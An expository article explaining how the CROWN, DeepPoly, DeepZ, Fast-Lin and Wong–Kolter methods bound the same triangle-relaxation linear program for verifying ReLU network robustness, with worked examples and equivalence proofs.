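# How CROWN, DeepPoly and the Wong–Kolter dual bound the same linear program for ReLU networks

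## The verification problem and its triangle relaxation

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network gives acceptable outputs on every input in some set. The set is usually infinite, so testing individual inputs cannot rule out a failure somewhere in it. For example, it might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel.

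Much of the work on this problem concerns networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Three families of fast methods for such networks appeared between 2017 and 2019. Fast-Lin and its successor CROWN carry a linear inequality backwards through the layers. DeepPoly came out of program analysis and substitutes expressions into one another. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) derives the third method from the duality theory of linear programming, the branch of optimisation in which the objective and the constraints are all linear. The papers share little vocabulary, but given the same settings, the methods compute the same number because they all bound the same linear program from below.

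### The network and the question

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Layer i takes the vector aᵢ₋₁ from the layer before it and computes

```
zᵢ = Wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ        aᵢ = max(0, zᵢ)
```

where training has fixed the matrix of weights Wᵢ and the vector of biases bᵢ, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The entries of zᵢ are the pre-activations and those of aᵢ the post-activations. The chain starts from the input, a₀ = x. The last layer, number k, has no ReLU, so the network's output is zₖ.

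The allowed inputs x are those within a distance ε of a centre x₀. If the distance is the largest change in any one coordinate, this set is a box; other norms give other balls. For a given direction c, the verification problem is to find p*, the minimum of c·zₖ over all x in the set.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) introduces the subject with the standard example, robust classification. A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest. Let c have a 1 in the position of the correct class, a −1 in the position of a rival class and zeros elsewhere, so that c·zₖ is the correct class's score minus the rival's. If p* is positive, the correct class scores higher than that rival on every allowed input. A classifier of handwritten digits has nine rivals to each correct answer, so checking one image takes nine such minimisations.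 It is better to bound the difference between the two scores directly, because bounding each score separately and then subtracting allows the two worst cases to come from different inputs.

### Why a lower bound is enough

Computing p* is hard because of the ReLUs. Fixing which ones are on (z at least 0) and which are off makes the network a linear function and the minimisation a linear program (LP), which is solvable in polynomial time. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns.

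Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that the problem is NP-complete, which would rule out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. They encoded 3SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of logical clauses, in a ReLU network. The clause x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃, for example, becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which equals 1 if at least one of the three 0/1 variables is 1, and 0 otherwise. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out two gaps in the proof. It did not limit the number of digits in the input that serves as a witness, and its device for forcing real-valued inputs close to 0 or 1 did not work. The device requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a tiny ε, but x = 1/2 also meets that requirement. Sälzer and Lange repaired both parts and proved that the problem is already NP-hard for a network with one hidden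 layer and one output, so the hardness does not depend on depth. If the number of ReLUs is capped at a constant, trying every activation pattern solves the problem in polynomial time.

Approximation is also hard in the worst case. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), which introduced Fast-Lin, Weng, Zhang and colleagues studied the smallest change to an input that alters the network's answer, measured as the sum of the absolute values of the change's entries. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound on that distance within a factor of roughly ln n, where n is the number of neurons.

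To prove that p* is positive, it is enough to find a positive number that is provably at or below p*. A negative lower bound is inconclusive, because the network may be at fault or the bound may be loose. In the terms of Liu and colleagues, such a method is sound (whatever it certifies is true) but not complete (it may fail to certify something true). When a bound is inconclusive, current verifiers split the input box into pieces and compute a new bound for each piece. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that processes tens of thousands of such pieces at once on a graphics processor. This search consists largely of computing lower bounds, so it also matters here that they are quick to compute.

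### The triangle

A neuron's pre-activation bounds are two numbers, l and u, that enclose its input z for every allowed input to the network. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always on and its output a equals z. If u is at most 0, the ReLU is always off and a = 0. In both cases the neuron is stable and acts linearly. Only an unstable neuron, with l below 0 and u above 0, needs approximating.

For an unstable neuron, Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced the equation a = max(0, z) with three linear inequalities:

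```
a ≥ 0        a ≥ z        a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)
```

Plotted with z on the horizontal axis and a on the vertical axis, they enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Two of its sides are the graph of the ReLU over [l, u], so the triangle contains every pair (z, a) that can occur. It is the smallest convex set that does, because any convex set containing the three corners contains the whole triangle. The triangle is therefore the convex hull of the graph, and replacing the ReLU with it is called the triangle relaxation.

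The relaxation also allows the interior of the triangle, which contains pairs that no ReLU produces. The error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows any value from 0 to −ul/(u − l). This upper limit is 1/2 when l = −1 and u = 1, and rises to 1 when l = −2 and u = 2. Tighter bounds on z therefore give a tighter relaxation.

One might expect to have to add l ≤ z ≤ u as a separate constraint. There is no need, because the three inequalities already imply it:

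- Combining a ≥ 0 with the upper line gives 0 ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Both u and u − l are positive, so z ≥ l.
- Combining a ≥ z with the upper line gives z(u − l) ≤ u(z − l), which simplifies to −lz ≤ −lu. Since −l is positive, z ≤ u.

Putting a triangle in place of every unstable ReLU turns the verification problem into the following program.

```
minimise     c·zₖ

subject to   a₀ = x,  with x within ε of x₀
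             zᵢ = Wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ                       for i = 1, …, k

and, for each hidden neuron,
             a = z                                   if l ≥ 0
             a = 0                                   if u ≤ 0
             a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  (u − l)a ≤ u(z − l)     if l < 0 < u
```

This is called the fixed-bounds LP because every l and u in it is a constant. Every run of the network satisfies the LP's constraints, so the LP's minimum is at most p*. The program is linear when the input set is a box. When the input set is a Euclidean ball, the constraint on x is nonlinear but still convex.

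Wong and Kolter write the program in this form. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) instead keeps l ≤ z ≤ u as an explicit constraint on every neuron. The two versions agree for unstable neurons, by the argument above, but the extra constraint can raise the minimum for stable neurons, though only if the bounds are tighter than those implied by the constraints on earlier layers.

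### Where l and u come from

In the first layer, the bounds are exact and take almost no computation. A neuron with weights w and bias b has z = w·x + b, and over a box z ranges from w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖₁ to w·x₀ + b + ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

Beyond the first layer, finding l means solving the verification problem again for a single neuron. A pre-activation is a linear function of the previous layer's output, just as c·zₖ is, so one cuts the network off at that neuron, replaces c with the neuron's row of weights, and minimises. Reversing the sign of the row and minimising again yields u. The bounds have to be computed layer by layer, because the program for a neuron in layer 3 requires the triangles of layers 1 and 2, which in turn require l and u for those layers. If the bounds on all earlier layers are correct, the relaxed set contains every actual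 run of the network, so the bound it gives for the next neuron is also correct.

Interval arithmetic takes much less computation but gives much looser bounds, because it lets each entry of aᵢ₋₁ vary over its own range independently of the others and adds up the extremes. Wong and Kolter tried this on a random network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons. One output varied only between 1.81 and 1.85, and the triangle relaxation followed that range closely, but layer-by-layer intervals put the same output between −11.68 and 13.47. Ehlers used interval arithmetic only to get initial values of l and u. He then built the LP, minimised and maximised each node's value over it, rebuilt the LP with the tighter bounds, and repeated the process if that seemed worthwhile.

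Two LPs whose constraints have the same form can therefore have different minima, depending on where their constants l and u come from. The fixed-bounds LP takes any valid l and u as input, while the full LP computes each l and u by solving a triangle LP for that neuron. Salman and colleagues ran the full LP as LP-ALL and a fixed-bounds LP as LP-LAST, which takes its l and u from Wong and Kolter's fast method and solves only the final program exactly. Narrower bounds give smaller triangles that lie inside the larger ones, so the full LP is at least as tight as a fixed-bounds LP whose constants come from a looser relaxation. The order can reverse if the supplied constants are better, for example exact bounds from an exhaustive solver.

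### Reading off a bound without solving the program

Every feasible point of a minimisation gives an upper bound on the minimum. A proof of robustness needs a lower bound, and there is a way to get one without running a solver. Consider this small program in two non-negative variables s and t:

```
minimise     2s + 3t
subject to   s + t ≥ 2,   s + 2t ≥ 3
```

Adding the two constraints gives 2s + 3t ≥ 5. The left side is the objective, so the objective is at least 5 at every feasible point. Adding t ≥ 0 to twice the first constraint gives the valid but weaker bound 2s + 3t ≥ 4. The point s = t = 1 is feasible and has objective value 5, so the first bound is the best possible.

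In general, we can derive a lower bound by writing each inequality with the larger side on the left, multiplying it by a nonnegative number (a negative one would reverse it), multiplying each equation by any number, and adding the results. If the variables on the left then match the objective, the constant on the right is a lower bound on it. Multipliers that meet this condition form a dual feasible solution. Weak duality says that the resulting bound never exceeds the true minimum. Strong duality says that the best multipliers reach the minimum under suitable conditions, but it is not necessary for a proof.

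For the fixed-bounds LP this gives a chain of inequalities:

```
value of any dual feasible solution  ≤  minimum of the fixed-bounds LP  ≤  p*
```

A positive dual bound certifies the network. Poor multipliers can make the bound too loose to be useful, but it remains valid, so *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, counts any feasible dual solution as a valid verification. A fast method can therefore choose multipliers by a simple rule, though the bound may be looser.

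### One LP per neuron

Solving the programs exactly soon takes a lot of computation. Each neuron beyond the first layer needs two LPs, one for l and one for u, and the programs grow with depth because each contains all the layers before it. A network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each requires 4,096 LPs per image before the first LP for the output.

Weng and colleagues timed the difference on one processor core. For a two-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, their LP-based baseline took 20.8 seconds per image with a box as the input set, and Fast-Lin took 156 milliseconds. With a Euclidean ball, the times were 195 seconds and 128 milliseconds. The more thorough variant, LP-Full, was infeasible on every network of that size or larger. Salman and colleagues later solved the full LP for networks trained on MNIST and the small colour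 images of CIFAR-10, but they needed a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes, and their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. Even so, they could search for the largest certifiable ε on only ten images per dataset.

Wong and Kolter also wanted to train networks to be provably robust, which requires a new bound for every training example and every rival class each time the weights change. They judged conventional LP solving "not tractable" for this.

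Each family of methods started from a different place but replaced the solver with a few passes of matrix arithmetic through the layers. Weng and colleagues noted at the time that, for a particular choice of lines and multipliers, their framework and Wong and Kolter's "coincidentally produce the same procedure" for bounding each layer, although theirs works directly with linear inequalities and Wong and Kolter's uses a dual LP.

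## How CROWN propagates a linear bound backwards

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced CROWN as a generalisation of Fast-Lin. Both methods start from c·zₖ and rewrite it as a linear function of successively earlier layers until only the input x remains. Rewriting through a weight matrix is exact, but at an unstable ReLU the method approximates the output with a straight line in the ReLU's input, chosen so that the total can only go down. The result is a linear function of x that lies at or below c·zₖ for every allowed input, and a short formula gives its minimum.

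### One backward pass

Assume for now that we already have valid bounds l and u for every hidden neuron. Suppose the backward pass has reached layer i, so that c·zₖ ≥ gᵢ·zᵢ + dᵢ for some vector gᵢ and number dᵢ. At the output, gₖ = c and dₖ = 0, so the two sides are equal.

To carry the bound back through the weights of layer i, CROWN substitutes zᵢ = Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ. The term gᵢ·zᵢ becomes hᵢ₋₁·aᵢ₋₁ + gᵢ·bᵢ, where hᵢ₋₁ = Wᵢᵀgᵢ holds one coefficient for each neuron in layer i − 1.

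To get past the ReLUs, take the neurons one at a time. A neuron with coefficient h contributes h·a to the total. If it is stable, a is either z or 0 and nothing is lost. If it is unstable, the sign of h decides which line to use:

- When h is non-negative, h·a is smallest when a is smallest. The lower line a ≥ αz gives h·a ≥ αh·z.
- When h is negative, h·a is smallest when a is largest. The upper line gives h·a ≥ h·u(z − l)/(u − l). This line does not pass through the origin, so there is a constant left over, −h·u·l/(u − l), which is negative and goes into d.

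The whole recursion is then as follows.

```
start     gₖ = c,   dₖ = 0

for i = k, k−1, …, 2
          hᵢ₋₁ = Wᵢᵀ gᵢ
          gᵢ₋₁ = s·hᵢ₋₁                        (neuron by neuron)
          dᵢ₋₁ = dᵢ + gᵢ·bᵢ + sum of all t

          where each neuron in layer i−1, with coefficient h, has
          s = 1            t = 0                    if l ≥ 0
          s = 0            t = 0                    if u ≤ 0
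          s = α            t = 0                    if l < 0 < u and h ≥ 0
          s = u/(u − l)    t = −h·u·l/(u − l)       if l < 0 < u and h < 0

end       g₀ = W₁ᵀ g₁,   d₀ = d₁ + g₁·b₁
          c·zₖ ≥ g₀·x + d₀   for every allowed x
```

The last step is to minimise g₀·x + d₀ over the inputs within ε of x₀. If these inputs form a box, the minimum is the value at x₀ minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of g₀'s entries, as for a neuron in the first layer. For a general norm, the amount subtracted is ε‖g₀‖∗, where the dual norm ‖g₀‖∗ is the largest value of g₀·y over all y of norm at most 1. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. The dual of the norm that sums the absolute values of the entries is the largest absolute value among them.

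Zhang and colleagues state the linear function as their Theorem 3.2 and its minimum as Corollary 3.3. Their theorem holds for any activation function that one can enclose between two lines on [l, u], and they work out the lines for tanh, sigmoid and arctan as well as for ReLU. They write each line as a slope times a shifted input, so the constants join the biases inside one bracket:

```
c·zₖ  ≥  g₀·x₀ − ε‖g₀‖∗ + Σ gᵢ·(bᵢ + θᵢ)        (sum over i = 1, …, k)
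```

Here θ is −l for an unstable neuron with a negative coefficient and 0 for every other neuron. The theorem also gives an upper bound, with the two lines exchanged. Running the pass on −c and negating the result gives the same upper bound. The vectors gᵢ are also multipliers in a dual solution of the triangle LP.

### Why the bound is valid

We prove by induction, working backwards from the output, that c·zₖ ≥ gᵢ·zᵢ + dᵢ for every allowed input and every i from k down to 1.

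For i = k the two sides are equal. Suppose the claim holds for layer i. Substituting the weights and biases leaves the value of the bound unchanged. The ReLU step then replaces each term h·a with a lower bound on it. Both lines are valid because z lies between l and u, and multiplying a lower bound on a by h ≥ 0, or an upper bound on a by h < 0, gives a lower bound on h·a. Summing over the neurons gives the claim for layer i − 1. At layer 1, substituting z₁ = W₁x + b₁ completes the proof.

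The bound is valid whenever α lies between 0 and 1 and l and u are correct. Poor choices that still meet these conditions only make the bound looser.

Li and colleagues state the algorithm for any computation graph, meaning a function built from elementary operations whose results may each feed several later ones. Their version visits an operation only after every operation that uses its output has passed back its coefficients. It adds these together, then multiplies the positive sums by the operation's lower line and the negative sums by its upper line. On a plain chain of layers, this is the recursion above. It also works for sines and products of two variables, since these have linear bounds on a box. For the proof of soundness, they cite *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), which extended the backward pass to general graphs.

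### The pass in numbers

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, work through a small example by hand. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons, one output and no biases:

```
W₁ = [  2   1 ]      W₂ = [ 4  −2 ]      W₃ = [ −2   1 ]
     [ −3   4 ]           [ 2   1 ]
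```

The input set is the box with centre (0, 1) and ε = 2. Interval arithmetic gives pre-activation bounds of [−5, 7] and [−10, 18] in layer 1, and [−36, 28] and [0, 32] in layer 2. The lower slope α is 0 throughout.

| Position of the pass | Coefficients | Constant so far |
|---|---|---|
| outputs of layer 2 | (−2, 1) | 0 |
| inputs of layer 2 | (−0.875, 1) | −31.5 |
| outputs of layer 1 | (−1.5, 2.75) | −31.5 |
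| inputs of layer 1 | (−0.875, 0) | −35.875 |
| network input x | (−1.75, −0.875) | −35.875 |

In layer 2, the neuron with coefficient −2 is unstable, so CROWN replaces its ReLU with the upper line, whose slope is 28/64. The other neuron is always on and keeps its coefficient. In layer 1, both neurons are unstable. CROWN uses the upper line, with slope 7/12, for the neuron with coefficient −1.5, and the lower line for the neuron with coefficient 2.75. At α = 0 the lower line is zero, so that neuron drops out of the sum.

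At the centre of the box, the final function equals −0.875 − 35.875 = −36.75. The worst perturbation subtracts 2 × (1.75 + 0.875) = 5.25, so the bound is −42. The true minimum is −33, and interval arithmetic gives a bound of −56. Most of the constant comes from the neuron with bounds [−36, 28], where the triangle's upper edge is far above the ReLU.

### Choosing the lines

The upper line in the recursion is the top edge of the triangle. Any line that is never below the ReLU on [l, u] must be at least 0 at l and at least u at u, so it lies on or above that edge throughout the interval.

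No single lower line is best in the same way. A line αz stays below the ReLU exactly when α is between 0 and 1. It matches the ReLU for negative z when α = 0 and for positive z when α = 1. Increasing α between these values tightens the bound for positive z but loosens it for negative z. The choice of α affects only neurons whose coefficient is positive when the backward pass reaches them.

Fast-Lin gives the lower line the same slope as the upper line, α = u/(u − l), which Weng and colleagues chose for computational efficiency. The sign of h then affects only the constants, not the vectors gᵢ. The lower and upper bounds on a neuron are therefore parallel linear functions of x, and one set of matrix products serves for both. Fast-Lin can also store the product of a weight matrix and its slopes and reuse it when bounding the next layer.

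CROWN allows the two slopes to differ. Its adaptive slope is 1 when u is at least |l| and 0 when u is smaller, a rule that DeepPoly shares. The justification is about area. The region between the line αz and the ReLU consists of two thin triangles, one on each side of zero, with a total area of

```
α·l²/2 + (1 − α)·u²/2
```

This area is linear in α, so it is smallest at α = 0 if |l| > u and at α = 1 if u > |l|. The adaptive slope therefore gives an area of min(u, |l|)²/2. The parallel slope, α = u/(u − l), gives u|l|/2, which is larger unless u = |l|.

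For a neuron with l = −3 and u = 1, the upper line is a ≤ (z + 3)/4, so the parallel slope is 1/4. The adaptive slope is 0 because |l| > u. The table below compares these slopes and α = 1 on two objectives, the neuron's output a and the difference a − z. The difference can arise if a second neuron, whose input z + 3 is never negative, also carries z to the output. The true minimum of both objectives is 0.

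| Lower slope | Area below the ReLU | Lower bound on a | Lower bound on a − z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (adaptive) | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 1/4 (parallel) | 1.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 4.5 | −3 | 0 |

The adaptive slope gives the exact answer for a alone. For a − z it gives the worst answer of the three, and the slope with nine times the area gives the exact one. The area depends only on that neuron's l and u, but the best slope also depends on how z enters the rest of the objective.

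The same thing happens in the example of Marzari and colleagues. The only neuron there that uses the lower line has bounds [−10, 18], so the adaptive rule would set the line's slope to 1 instead of 0. With everything else unchanged, the final coefficients become (−10, 10.125) and the bound drops from −42 to −66, which is worse than the −56 from interval arithmetic.

This also happens beyond small examples. In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) traced the very loose bounds that CROWN often gives on networks trained with interval bounds to the choice of lines. Interval arithmetic is a special case of CROWN, with horizontal lines above and below each ReLU, and they proved that CROWN is never looser than interval arithmetic if α is 0 for every unstable neuron. But 0 is not the best slope in general. The *Supplementary Materials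 for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* report tests of relatives of CROWN that need less computation, in which the adaptive slope generally gave tighter bounds than a slope of 0 on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network. Later methods optimise each α for the given objective instead of using a fixed rule.

### What the adaptive slope gained in 2018

Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin on the ReLU networks, test images and target classes from the Fast-Lin experiments. For each image, they used binary search to find the largest ε at which each method could prove that the network would not switch to the target class. They needed a search because ε appears in the final formula both as a linear term and through every l and u, which determine the slopes.

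The following averages are for box-shaped input sets and randomly chosen target classes.

| Network | Fast-Lin: largest ε | CROWN: largest ε | Gain | Time per image, Fast-Lin → CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.03083 | 0.03353 | 9% | 0.18 s → 0.17 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 21% | 1.5 s → 3.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.00170 | 0.00212 | 25% | 19.6 s → 36.7 s |
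| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 26% | 9.0 s → 16.7 s |

The paper's main claim is an improvement of up to 26%, but its detailed results reach 28% on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with the least likely class as the target. The gain is larger on the deeper networks, which makes sense if a looser line in one layer also loosens l and u in all later layers. The paper reports less than double the computation, although the time more than doubled on the four-layer MNIST network. Some extra work is unavoidable because unequal slopes give the lower and upper bounds different coefficients.

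A 26% gain is small compared with the remaining uncertainty. On the seven-layer network, the best attack needed an average perturbation of 0.0218 to force the target class, about thirteen times what CROWN could certify. The smallest perturbation that would force it lies between these two values.

### Bounds for the hidden neurons

CROWN also computes l and u layer by layer, with each neuron's row of weights in place of c, but it runs a backward pass instead of solving the full LP. The pass for a neuron in layer k crosses k − 1 layers of ReLUs to reach the input.

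In practice, a program bounds a whole layer at once by starting from the full weight matrix instead of a single row. If every layer has n neurons, each step back then multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes on the order of n³ operations. Bounding layer i requires i − 1 such products, so a network of m layers requires 1 + 2 + … + (m − 1) = m(m − 1)/2 of them. The total running time is therefore O(m²n³), as Zhang and colleagues state. A single pass for one direction c multiplies a vector by m matrices, and Li and colleagues compare its running time to that of an ordinary gradient computation. The pass takes only about mn² operations, so CROWN spends nearly all its computation on bounding the hidden neurons.

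Memory can limit the backward pass before running time does, because the pass has to store a coefficient for every pair of neurons in the two layers it connects, and convolutional networks have very wide layers. Lyu and colleagues found that CROWN needed more than 12 GB of memory to verify one CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer convolutional network.

One proposal is to stop each pass early. Computing a layer's l and u already gives linear bounds on that layer in terms of x, so a later pass can go back a fixed number of layers and then substitute those bounds. If each pass goes back only one layer, the total computation grows linearly with depth. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) describes a simpler way to reduce computation, CROWN-IBP, which bounds all the hidden neurons with interval arithmetic and makes one backward pass from the output.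 The worked example above follows the same scheme.

Li and colleagues call the full recursive computation the "simplest and tightest" way to obtain l and u. It is usually tighter than interval arithmetic, but not always. In the worked example, a backward pass with adaptive slopes gives bounds of [−40, 38.7] for the neuron whose interval bounds are [−36, 28]. Both ranges are valid, so a program can compute both and keep the tighter bound at each end.

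The bounds l and u determine the linear program that the final pass bounds, so any comparison between CROWN and another method has to use the same l and u for both.

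## DeepPoly's back-substitution and why it gives the same numbers

DeepPoly comes from abstract interpretation, a technique for proving facts about a program without running it on every input. An abstract interpreter works with descriptions of sets of values, such as "between −1 and 1", instead of the values themselves. The descriptions it can use make up its abstract domain. For each kind of statement, it has an abstract transformer, a rule that turns a description of the values before the statement into a description of the values after it. A transformer is sound if the new description covers every value that the statement can produce. The description may also cover other values, so a sound analysis may be incomplete. A trained network is a program without loops, so the interpreter needs to go through its statements only once.

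### What DeepPoly stores

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduced DeepPoly together with a domain designed for networks. Every value in the network gets its own variable, so a hidden neuron has one variable for its pre-activation and another for its post-activation. For each variable, DeepPoly stores four things:

- a lower bound that is a linear expression in earlier variables
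- an upper bound of the same form
- two numbers, l and u

The linear expressions for all the variables together define a polyhedron. The intervals [l, u] must enclose that whole polyhedron, not only the values the network actually takes.

When the program assigns a variable a linear combination of earlier variables, both expressions equal that combination, so they are exact. They are also exact for a stable ReLU. For an unstable ReLU with input z and output a, the upper expression is the top edge of the triangle, and the lower expression is αz, where α is 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area. The interval for a is [αl, u]. With α = 1, this interval includes negative numbers, which a ReLU never outputs. Replacing αl with 0 would still give a valid bound for the network, but it would break the rule that the interval must enclose the polyhedron, because the constraint a ≥ z allows a to be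 negative.

DeepPoly keeps only one of the triangle's two lower edges to limit the number of bounds it has to track. If it kept both, an expression containing p unstable neurons with positive coefficients would have 2ᵖ lower bounds, because each of those neurons could use either edge.

DeepPoly's area rule ranks the slopes α = 0 and α = 1 in the same order as CROWN's, although the two rules measure different areas. Singh and colleagues measure the whole region between the lower and upper lines, which has area u(u − l)/2 for α = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for α = 1. Zhang and colleagues measure only the part of that region below the ReLU. The order is the same because, for either slope, the first area exceeds the second by −ul/2, the area of the triangle between the ReLU and the upper line.

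### Back-substitution, step by step

The intervals for the pre-activations come from back-substitution. To find l for a new variable, DeepPoly starts from its lower expression and eliminates the variables in it:

```
repeat   replace each term h·v with
             h·(lower expression of v)     if h ≥ 0
             h·(upper expression of v)     if h < 0
until    only a number is left; this number is l
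```

Exchanging "lower" and "upper" gives u. The DeepPoly paper illustrates the procedure on a small network with two inputs, v₁ and v₂, each between −1 and 1:

```
v₃  ← v₁ + v₂            v₄  ← v₁ − v₂
v₅  ← max(0, v₃)         v₆  ← max(0, v₄)
v₇  ← v₅ + v₆            v₈  ← v₅ − v₆
v₉  ← max(0, v₇)         v₁₀ ← max(0, v₈)
v₁₁ ← v₉ + v₁₀ + 1       v₁₂ ← v₁₀
```

Both v₃ and v₄ range over [−2, 2], so both ReLUs in the first hidden layer are unstable. Their upper bounds are v₅ ≤ 0.5v₃ + 1 and v₆ ≤ 0.5v₄ + 1. The two possible lower slopes, 0 and 1, give relaxations of equal area here, and DeepPoly uses 0. The table shows the back-substitution for the lower bound on v₈ alongside the corresponding quantities in CROWN's recursion.

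| DeepPoly's expression | What produced it | The same step in CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| v₅ − v₆ | the assignment to v₈ | h₁ = (1, −1) |
| −0.5v₄ − 1 | v₅ ≥ 0 and v₆ ≤ 0.5v₄ + 1 | g₁ = (0, −0.5), d₁ = −1 |
| −0.5v₁ + 0.5v₂ − 1 | v₄ = v₁ − v₂ | g₀ = (−0.5, 0.5), d₀ = −1 |
| −2 | v₁ ≤ 1 and v₂ ≥ −1 | g₀·x₀ + d₀ − ε‖g₀‖₁ = 0 − 1 − 1 |

DeepPoly and CROWN match in general because every variable is one of three kinds: a linear combination of the previous layer, a ReLU output or an input. For a linear combination, the lower and upper expressions are equal, so the sign of h makes no difference. Substituting for a whole layer of these variables multiplies the coefficients by Wᵀ and adds the biases to the constant. For a ReLU output, the sign of h selects the lower or upper line, as in CROWN. For an input, the two expressions are the ends of its range, and a positive coefficient takes the lower end while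 a negative one takes the upper end. This minimises a linear function over a box, so DeepPoly's last substitution is the same as CROWN's closing formula.

DeepPoly shows in the same way that v₁₁ always exceeds v₁₂. It adds the assignment v₁₃ ← v₁₁ − v₁₂ and finds the bounds [1, 4] for v₁₃, so the difference is always positive. Subtracting the separate intervals of v₁₁ and v₁₂ would give a lower bound of −1, which doesn't prove the claim.

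Singh and colleagues report that back-substitution for one variable takes O(n²L) operations in a network of L layers with at most n variables each. One backward pass of CROWN takes the same order of computation. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), which describes a GPU version of DeepPoly, notes that back-substitution takes more computation and memory than ordinary backpropagation, partly because it starts from every layer and not only from the last.

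### Proof that the bounds are equal

Suppose CROWN and DeepPoly analyse the same chain of layers over the same box in exact arithmetic. If they also use the same rule to choose α from l and u, and carry every pass back to the input, they compute the same l and u for every neuron and the same bounds on c·zₖ.

The proof is by induction over the layers. In layer 1, every pre-activation is a linear function of the input, and both methods compute its exact minimum and maximum over the box.

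Now suppose the intervals agree in layers 1 to i − 1. The lines for a neuron depend only on its interval and the rule for α, so the lines in those layers also agree. For a neuron in layer i with weights w and bias b, both passes begin with w·aᵢ₋₁ + b. If their coefficients and constants match before a layer of ReLUs, they still match after it, because both passes multiply each coefficient by the same slope and add the same constants. Both then multiply the coefficients by the same matrix and add the same biases. They therefore reach the input with the same linear function and find the same minimum. Exchanging the lower and upper lines gives the same argument for u.

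The intervals in layer i therefore agree, and by induction the intervals in all later layers agree too. The objective c·zₖ is also a linear combination, like v₁₃ in the example, so its bounds agree as well. The proof holds for any rule for choosing α, not just the area rule, as long as both methods use the same one.

In *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) remark in one sentence of their evaluation that DeepPoly "has the same precision as CROWN" and DeepZ the same as Fast-Lin. They measure precision as the percentage of images certified, which could be equal even if the underlying bounds were not. Salman and colleagues cite that sentence and make the stronger claim that each pair gives "numerically identical bounds". They say one can see this by translating between the papers' notations, but they do not write out an induction. The documentation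 of auto_LiRPA, a library for computing such bounds automatically, lists the two methods as a single backward mode, "CROWN/DeepPoly".

### DeepZ and Fast-Lin

The other pair looks less alike, because DeepZ works forwards. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, presented it as an abstract interpreter based on zonotopes. A zonotope describes each variable by an affine form,

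```
c₀ + c₁η₁ + c₂η₂ + …        with every η between −1 and 1
```

where the noise symbols η are shared among all the variables. Sharing lets the analysis keep track of how variables depend on each other: if two variables have the same affine form, their difference is exactly zero. Each input coordinate starts with its own symbol, and each unstable ReLU adds a new one.

At an unstable ReLU, DeepZ replaces the triangle with a strip between two parallel lines of slope λ = u/(u − l):

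```
a = λz + t,      0 ≤ t ≤ −λl
```

The new symbol represents the position t within the strip. Fast-Lin's two lines are the strip's edges, t = 0 and t = −λl.

The two methods agree if they start from the same l and u. Once each t is a free variable, the objective is a linear function of the inputs x and all the t's, each of which varies independently over its own range. DeepZ minimizes this function by setting every symbol to −1 or 1, whichever makes its term smaller, so its bound is the exact minimum over the strips.

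Fast-Lin computes the same minimum with a backward pass. When the pass reaches a neuron with coefficient h, the term to bound is h·a = hλz + h·t. To minimise h·t, Fast-Lin uses the lower line, t = 0, when h is non-negative and the upper line, t = −λl, when h is negative. The lines are parallel, so this choice affects only the constants. The chosen t's and the worst input x together give a point inside the strips where the objective equals Fast-Lin's bound. Since the bound is also valid everywhere in the strips, it is the objective's exact minimum over them. The same induction over layers as before then shows that the two methods also agree on every l and u.

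In the example network, both ReLUs in the first hidden layer have λ = 1/2. DeepZ computes

```
v₇ = 1 + η₁ + 0.5η₃ + 0.5η₄
```

which ranges over [−1, 3], so the next ReLU has λ = 3/4. Its output v₉ is at least −0.75, and v₁₃ = v₉ + 1 is at least 0.25. Fast-Lin starts from v₉ + 1 and goes down through 0.75v₇ + 1 to 0.75v₁ + 1, whose minimum is also 0.25. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) uses the first layers of this network to show that one can also compute DeepZ's bounds by back-substitution.

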